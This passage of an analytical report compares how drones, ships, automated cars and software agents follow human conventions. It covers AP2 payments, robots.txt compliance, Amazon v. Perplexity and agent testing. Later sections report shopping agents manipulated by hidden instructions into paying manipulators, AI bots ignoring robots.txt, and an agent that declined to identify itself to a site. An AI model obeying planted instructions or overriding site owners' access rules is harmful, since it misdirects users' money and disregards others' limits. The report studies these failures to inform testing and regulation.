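5. Would an existing RTCA standard, or another industry standard, be suitable?
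6. What are the drawbacks of requiring a failure warning?
7. How else could crewed aircraft make themselves electronically detectable?

All seven questions are about equipment, not whether drones should have priority. Evidently the FAA saw transmitters as the key to the dispute. It wrote that commenters who preferred to put the burden on drones had not solved the practical problems that others had raised.

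Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final rule had been with the White House's regulatory review office since 10 July. It was still there on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline.

### Communication between drones and other aircraft

ADS-B mostly carries information in one direction, from crewed aircraft to drones. The FAA, which forecast 1.18 million commercial drones by 2029, generally forbids drones to broadcast on it because large numbers of them could saturate the frequencies. A pilot who buys a transmitter therefore becomes visible to drones but still can't see them on a display.

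Drones broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID, but the FAA designed it for purposes such as helping police find a drone's operator. One researcher told the GAO that some beacons that met the standard had enough range for a pilot to avoid the drone, while others had only a fraction of that range. A planned traffic service would keep drones apart from one another but, according to an analysis quoted by General Aviation News (2025), would not connect them with crewed aircraft.

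In the long term, the FAA plans for all airspace users to share their positions electronically, with the first capabilities operating by about 2035. In February 2026, the GAO found that the agency had not set out the specific steps needed to achieve two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, such as who would do what and by when. The GAO recommended that it do so, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

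If Part 108 takes effect as proposed, pilots could lose priority years before they have a reliable way to detect the drones they must avoid. Even the portable transmitters might come late. The FAA had already written standards for one simple beacon, but no manufacturer had produced it, partly because of the cost.

### Who should pay

Putting transmitters on crewed aircraft may well be the cheapest solution overall, since drones will greatly outnumber the crewed aircraft that still need one. But that doesn't settle who should bear the cost.

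If a portable transmitter cost $1,000, an invented figure, supplying one to each of the 17,000 aircraft without electrical systems would cost $17 million, or about $14 for each of the 1.18 million commercial drones in the forecast. A small charge on drones could therefore pay for many of the devices. Drone operators have a good case for funding the change because they gain most from it. AOPA has asked for a subsidy like the rebate that the FAA offered before an earlier ADS-B requirement took effect.

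### Why ships keep their rules

By contrast, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been developing a code for autonomous ships that leaves the 1972 international collision regulations (COLREGs) in place. An autonomous ship must follow the same steering rules as any other and gets no priority for having nobody on board. A human master, who may be ashore, remains responsible for it. The IMO's timetable called for a voluntary code in 2026 and a mandatory one from 2032, which leaves time to learn from early ships.

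When two powered ships meet head-on or cross, the steering rules are much like those for aircraft. A ship with priority must at first hold its course and speed. It may act once the other ship is clearly failing to give way, and must act when the other ship can no longer prevent a collision on its own. The rules don't define either moment numerically, so the software's designers have to choose the thresholds.

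Every ship must also keep a lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Cameras and microphones might count as sight and hearing, although the 1972 text was plainly written with people in mind. The lookout is meant to fully appraise the situation, which takes more than detecting objects. An experienced officer who sees a fishing boat hauling in its nets may expect it to turn soon, while software might record only its position and speed.

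"Good seamanship" is harder still to specify. The COLREGs require it when a ship acts to avoid a collision, and under a separate provision, following the rules does not excuse neglecting the ordinary precautions of seamen. One fairly concrete part is that a change of course should be large enough for another ship to notice readily, so one turn of 30 degrees is better than a series of 5-degree turns. In Dragan and colleagues' terms, the rule requires legible motion. Software that only minimises the detour would tend to choose a turn that is too small.

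Ship software has done fairly well in ordinary encounters. In early 2022, the Japanese container ship *Suzaku* made a round trip of about 790 km through very busy waters between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay. Software controlled the ship for almost the whole voyage, with a crew ready to take over. But time under software control is a weak measure of conformance. If a crew takes over for just 1% of a 40-hour voyage, those 24 minutes could include the most difficult encounters.

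Much of the research has tested the steering rules in simulation, where a program can easily check which ship turned which way. Encounters among three ships are harder because the rules may require a ship to hold its course for one neighbour while turning for another, and the officer then has to rely on seamanship. Success in two-ship tests is therefore only limited evidence that software can keep a proper watch.

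Conformance is still more realistic for ships than for small drones. Two ships 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots have 12 minutes to act, and a large ship can easily carry radar, cameras and a powerful computer.

The COLREGs also provide for ships that can't manoeuvre normally. A ship laying cable, for example, shows red, white and red lights in a vertical line at night, and other powered ships under way must generally keep clear. It gets priority because it can't turn away, and other crews can see this from its lights. Part 108 would give priority to drones that can usually move aside, and most pilots would have no signal they could detect in time.

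### Lamps that mark automated cars

A signal can also help without changing who gives way. In 2023, Mercedes-Benz received permission in California and Nevada to fit turquoise lamps that light up when its automated system is driving. Few other vehicle lights are turquoise, so people are unlikely to confuse the lamps with brake lights or indicators. A police officer who sees the lamps can understand why the person behind the wheel is looking at a screen, and a pedestrian can know not to rely on eye contact.

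But the lamps also show people which cars are likely to yield, and by Millard-Ball's reasoning some pedestrians would take advantage. A city could try the lamps on a small fleet and record whether people cut in front of marked cars more often than unmarked ones. A lamp that stays on after a human has taken over would be worse than no lamp, so an assessor should test how the lamps fail.

### Choosing between conformance, a signal and a new rule

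A machine should follow the existing rule by default if it can do so at a cost its operator can reasonably bear, because other people then have nothing to learn or buy. Expense alone is a weak reason for an exemption, since any developer could save money by passing its duties on to others. An authority should ask for evidence that the equipment needed to comply is impractical, and ask again as that equipment improves.

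If the machine could follow the rule but lacks a piece of information, a signal is usually the better remedy. The signal has to cover nearly everyone and work nearly every time. If 95% of aircraft carry transmitters and a drone receives 95% of their signals in time, it still misses about one aircraft in ten. That may be acceptable in empty airspace, but elsewhere the drone needs a second way to detect traffic. It should also be clear when the signal has failed, and the signal should not make the machine much easier to exploit.

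Changing the rule makes sense when a signal can't solve the problem and conformance is either impractical or serves no purpose. The new duty must fall on someone who can carry it out. People must also be able to tell which rule applies from what they can see or hear at the time, and no encounter should leave both sides with priority.

Everyone's expectations also have to change together. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, it kept most traffic off the roads for several hours and then changed the whole country over at once. Part 108 would instead make priority depend on the airspace, the population below and the equipment on board.

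By these criteria, drones should generally keep yielding to crewed aircraft, helped by transmitters and, where many aircraft do not transmit, by other sensors. A narrower rule change could still be reasonable. AOPA itself accepts that a drone hovering to inspect a structure might have priority over passing aircraft if it is highly visible. Pilots could then see the drone, and it would stay where they expected it to be.

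## Applying conventions to software agents

An AI agent that browses websites, negotiates and buys things for its user generally doesn't need an authority's permission to operate, unlike a car, drone or ship. Conforming to human conventions can still earn it the trust of shops, websites and banks, which each decide whether to deal with it.

### Tenders and promises

Programs were copying human conventions long before language models existed. In *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), the computer scientist Reid Smith borrowed the way businesses put work out to tender:

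1. A program with a task to hand out, the manager, announces it, stating who is eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes.
2. Programs that can do the task send bids.
3. The manager awards the contract to the bidder it rates best.
4. The winner does the work and reports the result.

Smith's main example was a network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. No central planner needed information on what every sensor could do, because each sensor's bid included a description of its capabilities.

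The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, later standardised the messages. It drew on the philosophy of speech acts, which starts from the observation that saying "I promise" is itself an act and not just a description of one. FIPA defined 22 message types, including "request", "inform", "propose" and "refuse". The closest to a promise is "agree", with which an agent commits to doing what another has requested.

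An observer can easily check the order of the messages. A program that answers a call for proposals with "propose" or "refuse" has followed the protocol. But FIPA also defined messages by the sender's state of mind, so that an agent may "inform" another of something only if the sender believes it. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge pointed out that nobody can verify this from outside, and that even with the source code it is unclear what would count as a program's belief.

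Munindar Singh proposed in 1998 to define messages by the public commitments they create. An "agree" message, for example, commits the sender to doing the work. An observer can check only afterwards whether the sender kept that commitment, so a contractor can still win a tender by bidding ten minutes for a job that takes an hour. The conformance tests for trading algorithms have a similar limit, because they check messages but not the effect of those messages on the market.

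Agents built on language models make the problem worse because they can write a fluent promise in ordinary English, although nothing in the software connects that promise to what they do next.

### A purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

Online payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy". Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for purchases made by a software agent instead. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for login and authentication standards, adopted AP2 as a starting point for a common standard.

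Suppose a user wants size 42 running shoes for at most $120 and will not be there when the agent buys them. Under the current version, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent turns the request into two "open mandates", one limiting what it may buy and the other how it may pay.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the user these limits. The user confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates. They name the agent's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use them.
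3. The agent finds a pair of shoes, and the merchant sends back a signed statement of the item and price.
4. The agent signs two "closed mandates", which cover exactly that basket and that payment.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks that the payment is within the user's limits and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks that the basket is the one it signed and meets the user's limits, then asks its payment processor to take the money.
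7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. It and the merchant each issue a signed receipt.

The process is shorter if the user is present, because the user approves the finished basket directly. AP2's *Flow Examples* adds that a merchant who can't tell whether a limit has been met can return an error that brings the user back to decide.

Most of these steps prove something about authority. None proves that the agent chose well.

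| Step | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| User's limits signed | The user approved these limits for this agent | That the limits express what the user wanted |
| Basket signed by merchant | The merchant offered this item at this price | That the item is as good as described |
| Closed mandates signed by agent | The authorised agent chose this basket | That the choice was sensible |
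| Limits checked by credential provider and merchant | The purchase is within the limits | That no better purchase was available |
| Receipts | Who accepted or rejected what | Who should bear the loss from a mistake |

If 40 pairs of shoes meet the user's limits, one might cost $80 and last for years, while another costs $119 and falls apart in a month. If the agent buys the second pair, every signature is still valid. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to carry out all the checks. These checks enforce the user's limits but don't prevent a poor choice within them. A user who names the exact shoe model leaves the agent much less room to choose badly.

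The first step is the weakest because the agent drafts the limits, and the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. The user is supposed to catch mistakes when approving the limits, but the air traffic controllers in the MUFASA experiments accepted more advice when they were busy, and shoppers in a hurry may do the same.

AP2's overview also raises the question of who is accountable when a purchase goes wrong: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the card issuer. The signed mandates and receipts give all of them the same evidence, but the specification does not cover the rules for settling a dispute.

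Spending limits that cover several purchases are harder to check. If a user allows $200 a month across all shops, no single merchant can see how much the agent has already spent. EMVCo, which writes the technical specifications for card payments worldwide, proposed a remedy in a 2026 draft framework. Its "Intent Services" would keep a shared record of what the consumer authorised, which the parties to a payment could consult and update. Nobody is required to adopt the framework yet, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. AP2 was still in early pilots in July 2026, according to *AP2*, an adoption tracker from the software vendor Lumar.

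Consumers seem more cautious about letting agents pay than about letting them search. A survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

### How card networks identify agents

Before any payment, a shop has to decide whether the program visiting its site is a customer's agent or a malicious bot. Programs normally identify themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request, which anyone can fake. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay replace this string with a cryptographic signature. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how both build on a method from Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites.

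An agent's developer first registers with the card network, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. The agent then signs its requests with the matching private key. Each signature includes a start and end time, a number that the agent uses only once, and a tag saying whether it is browsing or paying. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, does the following:

1. It looks up the key in the directory.
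2. It checks that the signature is still in date.
3. It checks that nobody has used the number before, so that a thief can't copy an old request and send it again.
4. It reads the tag.
5. It verifies the signature itself.

A shop could then admit registered agents and turn away other automated traffic. Under Visa's scheme, the agent can also indicate whether its user already has an account with the shop (VentureBeat, *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*). Mastercard's scheme can pass on the contents of the basket, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts (Fourez, 2025, *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*).

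A valid signature proves that the request is recent and came from whoever holds a registered key. It works like a number plate, which helps the police find a car's owner but doesn't show how the car is driven. The developer can also replace the language model behind the key without any visible change in the signature. Mastercard says it verifies agents before letting them transact, but verifying who operates an agent does not test the agent's decisions.

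### robots.txt as a voluntary convention

Websites have had a simpler way to give bots instructions since 1994. A site's owner can put a text file called robots.txt at the root of the site, listing which pages each named bot may fetch and, in some cases, how long it should wait between pages. An owner might let Google's crawler fetch every page and ask all other bots to stay out of one folder. The Internet Engineering Task Force made the format a formal standard in 2022, but it isn't legally binding, and the file can't stop a bot that ignores it.

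In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) measured how well bots obey robots.txt files. They put progressively stricter versions on a busy university website for two weeks each and compared the bots' behaviour. The table shows compliance rates for some types of bot. SEO crawlers gather data that helps sites rank higher in search results, and headless browsers are ordinary browsers that a program runs without a screen.

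| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds between pages | Stay within one section | Fetch no pages at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| AI data scrapers | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| SEO crawlers | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Headless browsers | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Average of all categories | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

The first column overstates the bots' compliance. Many of them already waited 30 seconds before the file included that instruction, and a bot that visited only once counted as complying. The other two columns give the share of requests that went to permitted pages, which was less than half for the average bot.

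Individual bots differed widely. Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot complied fully with both bans. Bytespider, whose operator ByteDance (TikTok's owner) does not promise compliance, complied 0% and 2.8% of the time. The figures for AI assistants come from a single bot, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which complied with the complete ban but mostly violated the partial one. Some of the violations probably came from impostors using a reputable bot's name. The strict versions ran on only one site, so individual bots' rates could be quite different elsewhere.

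Compliance seems to have worsened since. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that it was 30% by the last quarter of 2025. TollBit helps publishers charge bots for access, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It also counts every request to a forbidden page, including those that the bot's operator considers exempt.

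Its figures for the first half of 2026 use a different measure, so they can't show whether the trend continued. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-User fetched forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their files. Newer agents committed fewer violations but also had fewer chances to do so. Only 9% of European sites banned Anthropic's Claude-User, for example. As with robotaxis and school buses, a fair comparison would divide each agent's violations by the number of times the rule applied to it.

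AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a user has asked for a page. In December 2025, OpenAI deleted its promise that ChatGPT-User would comply with the file, and it now says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply because a person started the request. Perplexity and Google take a similar position. Anthropic says all three of its bots comply with the file, including the one that fetches pages for users.

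A reasonable argument for the exemption is that browsers have never consulted robots.txt, and an agent that opens one page for one person does much the same job. But the site's owner loses a human visitor who might have seen an advertisement or bought a subscription. These requests are also no longer a small exception. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for agents, cites network data showing that user-triggered crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

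Incentives explain much of why bots disobey robots.txt. Unlike a driver who yields at a crossing, a bot that obeys gains nothing and loses access to the page. Search engines had more reason to cooperate because they depended on websites and sent visitors in return. An assistant that answers the question itself may send none. In Lewis's sense, robots.txt was at best a convention among companies that benefited from one another, and it weakens as that benefit disappears.

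Websites are turning to enforcement instead. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents and training crawlers from pages with advertisements on domains that newly join its network. More than a fifth of web domains use Cloudflare, so a bot that loses its trusted status with Cloudflare loses access to a lot of the web. But researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who used robots.txt to ban AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

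### Amazon v. Perplexity

Shops and agent developers also disagree about whether an agent must identify itself as an agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for users. When a user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next, according to the court's opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

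Before Perplexity released its Comet assistant, Amazon told it that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

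In March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on agents and the hacking law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges held that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the help of Perplexity's tool, so Perplexity was unlikely to have broken that law. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place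 on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The judges limited their decision to the facts before them and set no general principle about agents or about liability under other laws, according to Retail Insight Network. They decided who was probably accessing the site, not whether an agent may conceal what it is. The decision also does not require Amazon to serve every agent it detects. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further than the ruling in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

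Perplexity's side can point out that a person who sends a friend to the shops doesn't have to tell the shopkeeper. Amazon also has a commercial motive to keep rival assistants out, since it sells advertising on its pages and has its own assistant. But a shop has good reasons to know when a program is buying, such as detecting fraud or working out later who made a mistake. If an agent passes for its user, there is no separate record of its conduct, so nobody can tell whether it behaves better or worse than people do.

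The case for identification seems stronger, provided shops can't use it just to exclude competitors. As with the turquoise lamps on automated cars, others can exploit the label, and developers will be reluctant to use it as long as it mainly gets their agents blocked.

### Conventions that agents form themselves

Agents that deal mainly with one another may develop conventions that no human chose. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), using groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a name from a short list without seeing the other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent had a record of only its own last few rounds and no information that it belonged to a larger group.

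Each group nevertheless settled on a single name. Any name would have worked, as with Lewis's conventions, but the groups chose some names much more often than others, even when agents tested alone showed no preference. The bias came from the agents' interactions, so an assessor who examined each agent separately would have missed it.

A large enough minority of agents that always used a different name could also convert the whole group, and the size needed varied greatly between models. A company that ran many agents in a market might therefore be able to shift a convention in its favour. The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024 and rewarded only agreement, whereas buyers and sellers also have conflicting interests.

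### How agents choose among offers

Microsoft researchers studied agents with conflicting interests in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where customers' agents looked for restaurants and home repairs. In a typical experiment, 100 customer agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, compared offers and paid. The researchers knew what each customer wanted and what each business offered, so they could calculate how good each purchase was.

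The best models came close to the ideal result when the search gave them the right businesses to choose from. They did worse when the search returned more options, and most contacted only a few businesses however many they found. All the models tended to accept the first offer. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did.

A market full of such customers would reward businesses for speed and give them little reason to improve. The contract net addressed this problem in 1980 by setting a deadline and comparing all the bids after it passed. A designer could require a shopping agent to do the same.

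Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the customers' agents with invented awards, fake reviews or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks, while several other models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to the manipulator when the hidden instructions were strong. Newer models may well resist better. Still, a payment to a manipulator could pass every check in AP2 if the manipulator was a real merchant and kept its price within the user's limit.

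### Law-following AI

Payment protocols and robots.txt each cover a small part of what an agent does. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose a much broader standard, under which designers should build agents to obey the law and to refuse orders that would break it. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their users and commit crimes for them whenever it was useful.

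O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to give AI agents duties of their own, though not rights, and consider this most urgent for agents that exercise government power. They argue that a corrupt official now usually needs subordinates to carry out an illegal order, and some will refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An official with AI henchmen would not need those people. Courts could still punish the official afterwards, but only if somebody discovered the crime, which a government that controlled the investigators might prevent.

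Many legal duties depend on what a person intended or knew. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that programs have no intentions, so the law should hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards such as reasonable care. This approach avoids the question of what an agent believes, which had already caused difficulty for FIPA. It works less well when the courts cannot reach the person responsible, which is the case that most worries O'Keefe and colleagues.

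The law is also often unclear. In Amazon v. Perplexity, two federal courts reached opposite conclusions within five months about whether the same agent was probably breaking the same hacking law. In the meantime, a law-following agent could have refused a lawful errand or carried out an unlawful one. Asking the user wouldn't have helped, since the user knew even less about that law. An agent that refused whenever there was any doubt would be of little use, like a car that always yields.

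Laws can also be unjust. A human official may refuse to enforce a cruel law, while an agent built only to obey would enforce it everywhere. This is a reason not to make legality the agent's only standard, but it doesn't justify building agents that break the law on command. The proposal is strongest for serious and obvious crimes, where lawyers would agree that the act is illegal. An assessor could test for these by ordering the agent to commit them in a simulation.

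### What certification of agents exists

Certification in the strict sense hardly exists for shopping agents, but private schemes partly fill the gap. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, an auditor can certify that a company manages its AI responsibly, for instance by assessing risks and assigning responsibilities. The certificate covers the company's procedures, not the behaviour of any particular agent.

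AIUC-1, a standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, deals with agents more directly. An auditor reviews the safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or follow malicious instructions. They repeat the technical tests at least every three months, which helps because developers change their models often. The company also works with insurers, who would lose money if they covered agents that wrongly passed. The tests mainly check whether an agent does something harmful, so an agent that always took the first offer could pass them.

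EMVCo says it may develop common "Know Your Agent" tools that would identify the agent in a payment and pass on information about it. Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are drafting an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).

An assessor could build a test of judgement without much difficulty. They could set up a simulated market like Microsoft's, give the agent a few hundred shopping tasks with known best answers, and vary the order and speed of the offers. Some sellers should lie, and others should hide instructions in their product descriptions. If the agent bought the best item 90% of the time when that offer came first and 40% when it came last, the assessor would have found a serious fault that checking signatures could not reveal. The assessor would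 have to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, or developers would train their agents to pass.

Card networks are in the best position to require such a test, because they already decide which agents to register and can withdraw a registration. But they earn fees from purchases whether or not the agent chose well, so an independent body should set the pass mark.
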